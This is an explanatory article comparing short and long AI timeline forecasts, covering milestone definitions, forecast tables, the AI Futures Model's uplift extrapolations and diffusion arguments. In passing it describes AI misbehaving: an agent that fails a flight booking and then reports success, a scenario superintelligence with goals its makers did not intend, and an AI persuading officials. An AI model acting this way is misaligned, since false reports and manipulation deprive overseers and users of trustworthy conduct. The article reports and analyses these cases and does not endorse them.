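# Milestones and indicators for resolving disagreements about AI timelines

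## What is being forecast and how far apart the forecasts are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or have a stated effect on the world. The main disputes are about AI that matches human experts across most intellectual work, or AI that can do the research that produces better AI. Informed people disagree by decades about the dates. On the short-timeline view, AI will probably automate AI research within a few years and then advance much faster. On the long-timeline view, such AI is decades away, or its effects will spread over decades, as those of earlier technologies did. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, presents the short-timeline view. *AI as Normal Technology*, an equally 
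well-known essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the long-timeline view. Both were published in April 2025.

The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they use the same name for different events.

### Why a timeline is a distribution

Nobody knows the year, so a useful forecast spreads probability over many years. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The quartiles are the dates by which that probability reaches 25% and 75%, and the gap between them indicates how unsure the forecaster is.

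Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. By October 2025 it had about 1,800 forecasters. Their median forecast was then June 2033, with quartiles at October 2028 and June 2045. The later quartile is twelve years from the median, while the earlier one is less than five years from it. AI timelines are often skewed this way, because the arrival date cannot be earlier than today but could be much later than the median.

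In a distribution with a long late tail, the single most likely year usually falls before the median, and readers of *AI 2027* have often confused the two. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2027. Its authors' medians for highly capable AI at the time of publication were later, at 2028, 2031 and 2031, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that three of them wrote jointly with Narayanan, Kapoor and others in 2025. When the group lengthened its forecasts at the end of that year, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a "doom timeline" that had slipped by about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had explained that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out and were now "a bit longer still". (They have since become much shorter.)

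A pooled distribution is wide both because each forecaster is unsure and because the forecasters disagree. Its total variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions about AI, individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for roughly half of the variation in its experts' forecasts. If those experts all had the same central estimate, about half of the variation would remain.

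### One name, many events

The event being forecast is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has collected several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI, from "emerging" (on a par with unskilled people at non-physical tasks) to "superhuman" (better than every skilled person). On that scale, ChatGPT was already an emerging AGI. Other definitions set a financial threshold, such as $100 billion in profits. The same person could consistently forecast a different decade for each definition.

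The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point and still employ all its engineers, because the definition only concerns which it would give up if forced to choose. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds two later events. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

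Which of two people has the shorter timeline can depend on the event they are forecasting. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported views close to those of Eli Lifland, one of its authors, but with an earlier date for AC and a later one for TED-AI. People may also use "timelines" to mean forecasts of events other than AI reaching a given capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, lists several: the first effect on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction.

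A shared definition narrows the disagreement but does not end it. For their joint essay in Asterisk, the two camps defined "strong AGI" as AI systems that can learn, adapt, act independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI short of this would behave broadly like a normal technology, but that strong AGI within the next decade would not. At the time, the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen for its arrival were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that anyone could build it in a laboratory at all, because they see AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment and think that reaching it takes feedback from the real world, which limits the pace.

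### Milestones, indicators and cruxes

A milestone is a single event or capability whose arrival can be dated, such as the first Automated Coder. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is one. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that any announcement of AGI deserves little weight because a technology affects the economy only as it spreads, which takes decades, and because AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI.

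An indicator is something people track over time because it is evidence about which forecast is right. Many indicators come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, used to test AI systems. One of the most widely used indicators is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

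A forecaster needs a rule to get from an indicator to a milestone, and that rule may be less certain than the measurements. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo had already lowered the horizon he thought AC would require that spring, from three years of work to one at 80% success, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. A threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so if growth is exponential, this change alone brings AC forward by about six months.

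Indicators also differ in whether they change before an event (leading) or after it (lagging). Time horizons and the speed-up that engineers get from AI are leading indicators of automated coding, while national statistics on productivity and employment are lagging indicators. Lagging indicators need less theory to interpret, but by the time they change, few decisions may be left to make. Defining AGI by profits has this drawback, since profits come after the capability.

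A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Benchmark scores are not the crux for every pair of forecasters, even though Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree crucially about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so another year of rising scores might not bring their views any closer.

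Finally, a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The Metaculus question on general AI has detailed criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a prediction market. Among other things, a single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that these criteria could be too strict in one way and too lenient in another. They include robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, so a system that did most remote jobs might fail. But a system that could not do most remote jobs might pass, because the criteria don't cover pursuing long projects or having new scientific insights.

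Leaving the milestone undefined is worse. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks what anyone will score the prediction against in a year. Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing definition. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the phrase a testable meaning, then argues that the prediction will probably prove false.

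### The forecasts side by side

The table also draws on two other sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* gives the result of a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group.

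| Source and date | Who is forecasting | Event | Median, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The authors at the AI Futures Project | SAR, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same | TED-AI | 35–65% probability before 2028, depending on the author |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | About 1,800 self-selected users | One system that passes the Turing test and the other Metaculus criteria | September 2032 |
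| Forecasting Research Institute, answered April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | AI on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, answered April–May 2026 | AI experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, answered in 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |

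The Metaculus figure comes from a copy of the question's page that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. It is nine months earlier than the question's October 2025 forecast of June 2033.

The machine-learning researchers and the superforecasters both gave 2047, but this is a coincidence. The researchers answered three years ago, about a different event, and their forecast was changing quickly, having been 2060 in the 2022 survey. The superforecasters' 2047 is conditional. The Institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, and then asked for the year, assuming they did. The median answer to the first question was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The experts' conditional median of 2050 therefore implies a probability of AGI by 2050 of about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and their conditional 75% point of 2065 implies about 60%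 by that year. This puts their unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s, though only approximately, because multiplying separate group medians may not give the group's actual median. Comparing the experts' 2050 with the 2032 from Metaculus understates the gap in years and also compares two different events.

The SAR row is not comparable with any row below it, because a SAR could exist inside one company with nothing on sale to the public, and it need only be good at AI research. TED-AI is a closer match for the Institute's AGI, though beating top experts at virtually everything is a higher bar than beating the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks. Yet AI Futures puts roughly even odds on TED-AI before 2028, while the Institute's experts gave their AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 (a conditional 25%, times 0.8). The Institute's requirements on price and commercial availability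 might account for a few years of the difference. So might timing, because the experts answered half a year earlier, before the METR report on the pace of work at Anthropic that AI Futures names as its biggest single reason for updating. Most of the gap seems to reflect disagreement about what will happen rather than about definitions. Mowshowitz, who read the same METR report, puts a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

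The median expert in the Institute's survey expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before the panel's median forecast for AGI. These experts evidently think a system that can do a day's programming is still far from one that can replace professionals in every office job, which may be where forecasters disagree.

Forecasts of the same event can differ greatly depending on when the question is asked and who answers it. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters answered a question that used the Metaculus definition, and 80,000 Hours reports that their median estimate was a 25% chance by 2048. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by October 2028, about twenty years earlier under the same definition. Neither group is an obvious authority. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually keen on AI, and Todd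 (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

A safety law that takes three years to pass and bring into force would be in time if the experts' median forecast is right, but too late if the AI Futures Project's is. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback if nothing dramatic happens that year. Few policies meet both tests without large trade-offs, so learning early which forecasts are wrong would be very valuable.

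## The case that AI will soon automate AI research

The short-timeline view depends on the claim that AI will soon do the work of the people who build AI, and that each system it builds will be better at that work than the last. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion, Kokotajlo said that AI companies were "getting close to fully automating the AI research process". He thought full automation was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", though it might happen in 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate a lot after that, and today's weaknesses, such as the amount of data AI needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly.

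Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has come to a similar view. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an earlier episode of the same podcast, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his main short-term worry, that "the process of AI development itself is increasingly automated", which could quickly raise both the quality and quantity of research labour. He had changed his mind over the previous two months because of how well AI was doing on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of what METR and Anthropic had reported about the pace of work at Anthropic.

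AI produced a surge of mathematical advances in October 2026. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that these surpassed the previous decade's and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but it also attracts far more investment. Testing an idea for a better AI model often takes an expensive experiment, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without a data centre. The surge is therefore better evidence that AI can have good research ideas than that it can quickly find out which ones work. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also warns that any figure for the risk of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, since there is no quantitative model or comparable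 past event to base it on. His one-in-three estimate seems to be the same kind of judgement.

People inside the companies have been saying similar things for some time. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI is that "we can use it to do faster AI research". *2027*, a post on the personal blog The Random Archivist, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors, which then improve theirs). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more guarded in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026): "AI is speeding up our research, but it’s hard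 to say exactly how much." The magazine also found that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

### From writing code to choosing experiments

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Alexander, presents the argument as a story that begins with near-future AI agents and ends with a superintelligence whose goals its makers did not intend. In the story, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

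The individual details of the AI 2027 scenario don't have to be likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs acquire. The format may also make a scenario too fast. A commenter in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that someone who writes a scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will tend to underestimate the total time. Like an arrival date, each step's duration can exceed its most likely value by more than it can fall short of it, so early finishes don't cancel out the delays.

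The group has since turned the mechanism behind the story into a computer model. The model's three stages are automating coding, automating research taste and the intelligence explosion, according to LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), a podcast that reads out online essays.

Much of AI research consists of writing software: training programs, data tools, and code for experiments. An AI that could write all of it well enough would be the Automated Coder (AC). It would let researchers build experiments much faster, but they would still have a limited number of chips to run them on, so a tenfold speedup in coding would speed up progress by less than tenfold.

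Because chips are scarce, progress depends on choosing the right experiments to run. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead estimate that the best researchers have about four times as much of it as the median researcher. An AI that combined coding ability with enough research taste would be a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Halstead reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks test a narrower skill than deciding what a laboratory should spend a year on, which nobody can check in advance.

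In the third stage, automated AI researchers build better AI researchers, and their abilities eventually spread to everything else that experts do, which is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). How quickly this happens depends mainly on whether there is a "software-only singularity". In his discussion with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, described this as better AI using a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data so much more efficiently that the world gets something like ten years of progress in six months. This requires AI's ability to find improvements to grow faster than the difficulty of finding the remaining ones. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

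An obvious objection is that a shortage of chips would stop the loop. *AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers make better use of the chips they have, and that about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020 came from better algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while the supply of chips stayed fixed, overall progress would still be about five times as fast (10 × ½). But this assumes that algorithms could improve that quickly without more chips, which is the point in dispute, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that need chips.

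The group's own August model takes into account that a better training method helps only once someone has trained a new AI system with it, which slowed the predicted takeoff somewhat. Halstead also allows for unknown delays by making the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model simulates these stages many times with different assumptions, and the spread of results gives a probability distribution over dates. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computing power to reach the same capability, the same chips count for ten times as much. To make capability measurable, the model ties effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each AI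 model, based on many benchmarks. In August 2026 it put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. The AI Futures Model also acknowledges that treating training compute as one number that determines capability is becoming hard to defend.

The model then needs an estimate of the effective compute required for an Automated Coder (AC). At first the authors set this threshold using only time horizon. They chose a task length that an AC should manage and worked out when the trend would reach it. They admit that this method has two large weaknesses.

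The first problem, that no one knows the right task length, is made worse by how much horizons vary with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on easily checked software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's test suite, while horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long. The longest of these horizons is therefore 40 to 60 times the shortest, a difference equal to nearly two years of progress if horizons double every four months.

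The other weakness is that people disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. A horizon that doubles every four months becomes about a thousand times longer after ten doublings, or 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same growth takes 26 months, and the formula gives an infinite horizon at 40 months. Both curves can fit a few years of noisy measurements.

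In August the group therefore added two more ways of setting the threshold, one of which uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so the group extends that curve and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. They expect growth to slow, and note that revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

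Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The level of uplift that corresponds to AC is less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon, and it matters less whether growth is faster than exponential. But uplift is hard to measure. In early 2026, the newsletter Second Thoughts also pointed out that the group's own estimate of uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that time.

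### A worked extrapolation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's median estimates as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

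Counting from mid-August 2026, uplift should reach about 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November, before AC arrives in May 2028.

The choice of threshold matters little. Raising it from 20 to 32, which is what the full model gives in the median case, adds three and a half months. The other two inputs matter much more. With a doubling time of ten months, AC arrives in early 2030. With a current uplift of only 1.2, which was the top of the range in a METR study, the excess starts at 0.2 and AC arrives in May 2029. (METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.)

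The evidence for the doubling time is thin. Anthropic's surveys of its own employees gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to about three and a half months because the model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the bias may have grown as they became more enthusiastic. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable, since the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

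All three ways of setting the threshold gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found striking and which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because one person guessed the inputs to all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

They also adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%. After these adjustments, their August medians for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They differed far more about how late AC might arrive. Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, but Lifland did not reach 90% until October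 2070.

### How the forecasts moved

These medians have moved later and then earlier, and they are for different milestones, so the table separates them by milestone. The superhuman coder in the first row was the group's original coding milestone, similar to AC but somewhat more demanding.

| Date | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
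| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model with smaller early speed-ups |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue as further evidence |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Same update, harder milestone |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic |

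When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its underlying model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland distrusted the model and predicted 2030, which he still thinks was the better forecast. In November 2025, when events were behind the scenario's schedule, Kokotajlo said publicly that the group's timelines had lengthened a little.

The December revision came more from changes in modelling than from new developments in AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted that full coding automation would arrive three to five years later than the April model had predicted, largely because it estimated that AI would speed up research less before then.

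In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added three recent AI models, which made the trend look faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. About a third of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift came from his lower horizon requirement for AC, which is less measurable.

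The August forecasts moved earlier again, but some of the change might be because the authors began assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, they had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down.

In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical pace. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given that a probability of less than 4%. All the authors moved their SAR medians to 2027. Lifland's had been about 2030, according to a quote from him in Zvi Mowshowitz's writing. Kokotajlo's forecast changed more than the dates suggest, because his August date of November 2027 was for AI that can do all the coding, whereas his new date of 2027 is for AI that can replace the researchers.

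In December, the group lengthened its forecasts partly because it expected little speed-up before full coding automation. Eleven months later, it shortened them because METR seemed to have found such a speed-up. If METR's estimate is wrong, the group should reverse much of its November revision.

### Why slow adoption might not matter

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advanced AI will spread slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, because institutions are cautious. For example, they say that simple statistical tools decades old are still the norm in hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption, and that chatbots get around institutions because anyone can use one without asking permission. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals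 using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include anyone who uses AI, however little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The rest of the reply is that in *AI 2027* only the AI companies, the government and the military have to adopt AI quickly. The companies matter most because research gets automated there, and they are lightly regulated, skilled with AI and already using their own latest models. The rest of the economy, including doctors and lawyers, could take decades to absorb today's AI without delaying the intelligence explosion. Once a company had superintelligence, the argument goes, it could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The group concedes that factories would change more slowly,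 particularly where they need robots and new equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that knowledge of the real world takes a long time to acquire. Self-driving cars needed over two decades of cautious testing on roads, and AI can't speed up drug trials or experiments with economic policy. The group answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from data rather than a fixed limit. It argues that automated research would make AI learn more efficiently. But a teenager has already spent many years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, so the comparison probably makes the gap look easier to close than it is.

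Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The group agrees, since growth in its model is continuous, though very fast. It defends the claim that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. If that is true, the argument about adoption is much weaker.

### What would count against the forecast

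The group has named some evidence that would change its mind. In April 2026 it wrote that if nobody at the AI companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't happen by then. Some researchers at these companies expect automated AI research sooner than the group does, though many others have longer timelines. The group rightly gives the early forecasts only a little weight, because the companies benefit when people believe them.

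Measurements of uplift would be a better test. In a comment on the April update, a member of Kokotajlo's team wrote that a solid trend in how much AI helps programmers would be significantly better evidence than METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo's August numbers imply an uplift of about 5 by June 2027, so a careful study that still found 2 that summer would be strong evidence against his forecast. Halstead has suggested that uplift could stay that low if AI keeps getting more skilled without becoming more honest or better at judging what is true, because engineers would then have to keep checking its work.

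The group also adjusts its dates by comparing events with its scenario. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario is already failing this kind of test, because the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted.

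If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, that alone will prove little, because Kokotajlo gives that outcome nearly even odds and his forecast doesn't apply if companies or governments deliberately slow down.

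## The case that powerful AI will arrive or spread slowly

The long-timeline view rests on two arguments. The missing-capability argument is that AI still lacks abilities that most real work requires, such as coping with unusual situations and learning from a few examples, and will take a long time to acquire them. The diffusion argument is that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy, because people and institutions change slowly. Either argument could be right without the other, and different evidence bears on each. For example, a much better AI model would weaken the missing-capability argument but barely affect the diffusion argument.

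### What AI may still lack

In a joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, that it wouldn't be very surprising if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient flight but won't send the customer to London by mistake. An AI might get lost on the booking website, book nothing and then report success. Even if it does the task well on average, its worst mistakes can be far worse than any person's. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would probably fix such flaws within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

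Rare errors matter because long tasks have many steps. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete it 95% of the time, the AI must get 99.9% of steps right, which means making a tenth as many errors.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, disagreed about how long such improvements take. Cotra suspected that AI was unreliable mainly because it lacked one or two general skills: noticing its own errors and learning without huge amounts of data. In the example above, an AI that caught nine out of ten of its own errors would get the whole tenfold improvement at once. Narayanan accepted that reliability doesn't logically have to take long, but he thought it most likely would. He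 had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would be enough.

He also doubted that better reasoning would make up for a poor grasp of context. He likes to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model, letting it go first, so he always wins. When he asked why he was so good at the game, models would answer that he must be skilled at reading robot minds. Those answers didn't account for the game's need for simultaneous moves, which are impossible when players take turns in a chat. The models he tried are long out of date, so the example illustrates the kind of gap he means but isn't evidence about current AI.

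AI may also fall short on tasks with no checkable answer. Narayanan pointed out that the reasoning models of early 2025 were good in domains with clear correct answers but not in others, which seemed to be making AI's abilities more uneven. Cotra expected the unevenness to continue for a while and then perhaps disappear all at once, because a truly general system is what AI companies most want and they are working towards it directly.

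A list of missing abilities shows that powerful AI hasn't arrived, but it suggests that powerful AI is decades away only if the gaps are hard to close. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that there are many more fundamental research problems to solve than they had realised, and that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. Their original essay, quoted at length in the AI Futures Project's reply, gives some evidence for the second claim. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years despite well-known limitations. The essay also cites a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This is a reason to expect a slow change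 of paradigm if AI needs one, but it doesn't show that AI does.

Better measurement would help settle how large the reliability gap is. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper on evaluating AI agents, which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. If those measurements showed reliability rising as quickly as accuracy, the missing-capability argument would be much weaker.

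### From new methods to changed institutions

The diffusion argument doesn't depend on any of these gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor first made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan told Cotra that the world was "definitely headed" for a time when companies can't compete unless they let AI make their strategic decisions, though he thought this would take decades.

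*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay, centrally claims that AI affects society when people use it, not when someone invents it, and that several slow stages separate invention from use. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and the speed limits for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
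| Innovation in products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool | The last stretch of product development, and the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

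Products can fail even when the underlying method seems to work. *Lab vs. Life*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, discusses the essay and quotes its example of a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Early adoption is slow because people have to learn what a tool is good for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They think diffusion is only slightly faster now that new capabilities reach users instantly, because this removes just one of the delays, the years people once waited for an affordable computer and a decent internet connection.

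Adaptation may take the longest because it often requires many people to change together. Factories had to reorganise before they got much out of electricity, and air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier technologies have already captured much of the available gain. They add that in competitive fields such as law and science, higher productivity can simply escalate the competition. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, neither is better off.

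Radiology is perhaps their most striking example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Yet projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that a job may be more than its tasks. However, radiologists may have important skills that nobody has thought to test, in which case their continued employment supports the missing-capability argument instead.

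Cotra's main objection was that the speed of full adoption is the wrong measure. The date of full adoption depends on the most cautious professions, but she worried about the first place where AI has explosive consequences. Some users, such as criminals, don't wait for regulators to approve their tools. Narayanan agreed that massive risks could arise before the economy is fully automated, and named pandemics as the most worrying, but he saw them mostly as existing dangers that AI might make worse. The diffusion argument is therefore much stronger as a forecast of economic growth than as a reason to expect plenty of warning before a disaster.

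### Why a laboratory may not be enough

The diffusion argument alone explains why AI's effects would be slow, but not why powerful AI would be slow to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor connect the two by claiming that strong AGI requires feedback from the real world. They think AI has learned most of what it can from the internet, so developers now need data that only comes from real use. If they are right, slow adoption would also delay the development of powerful AI.

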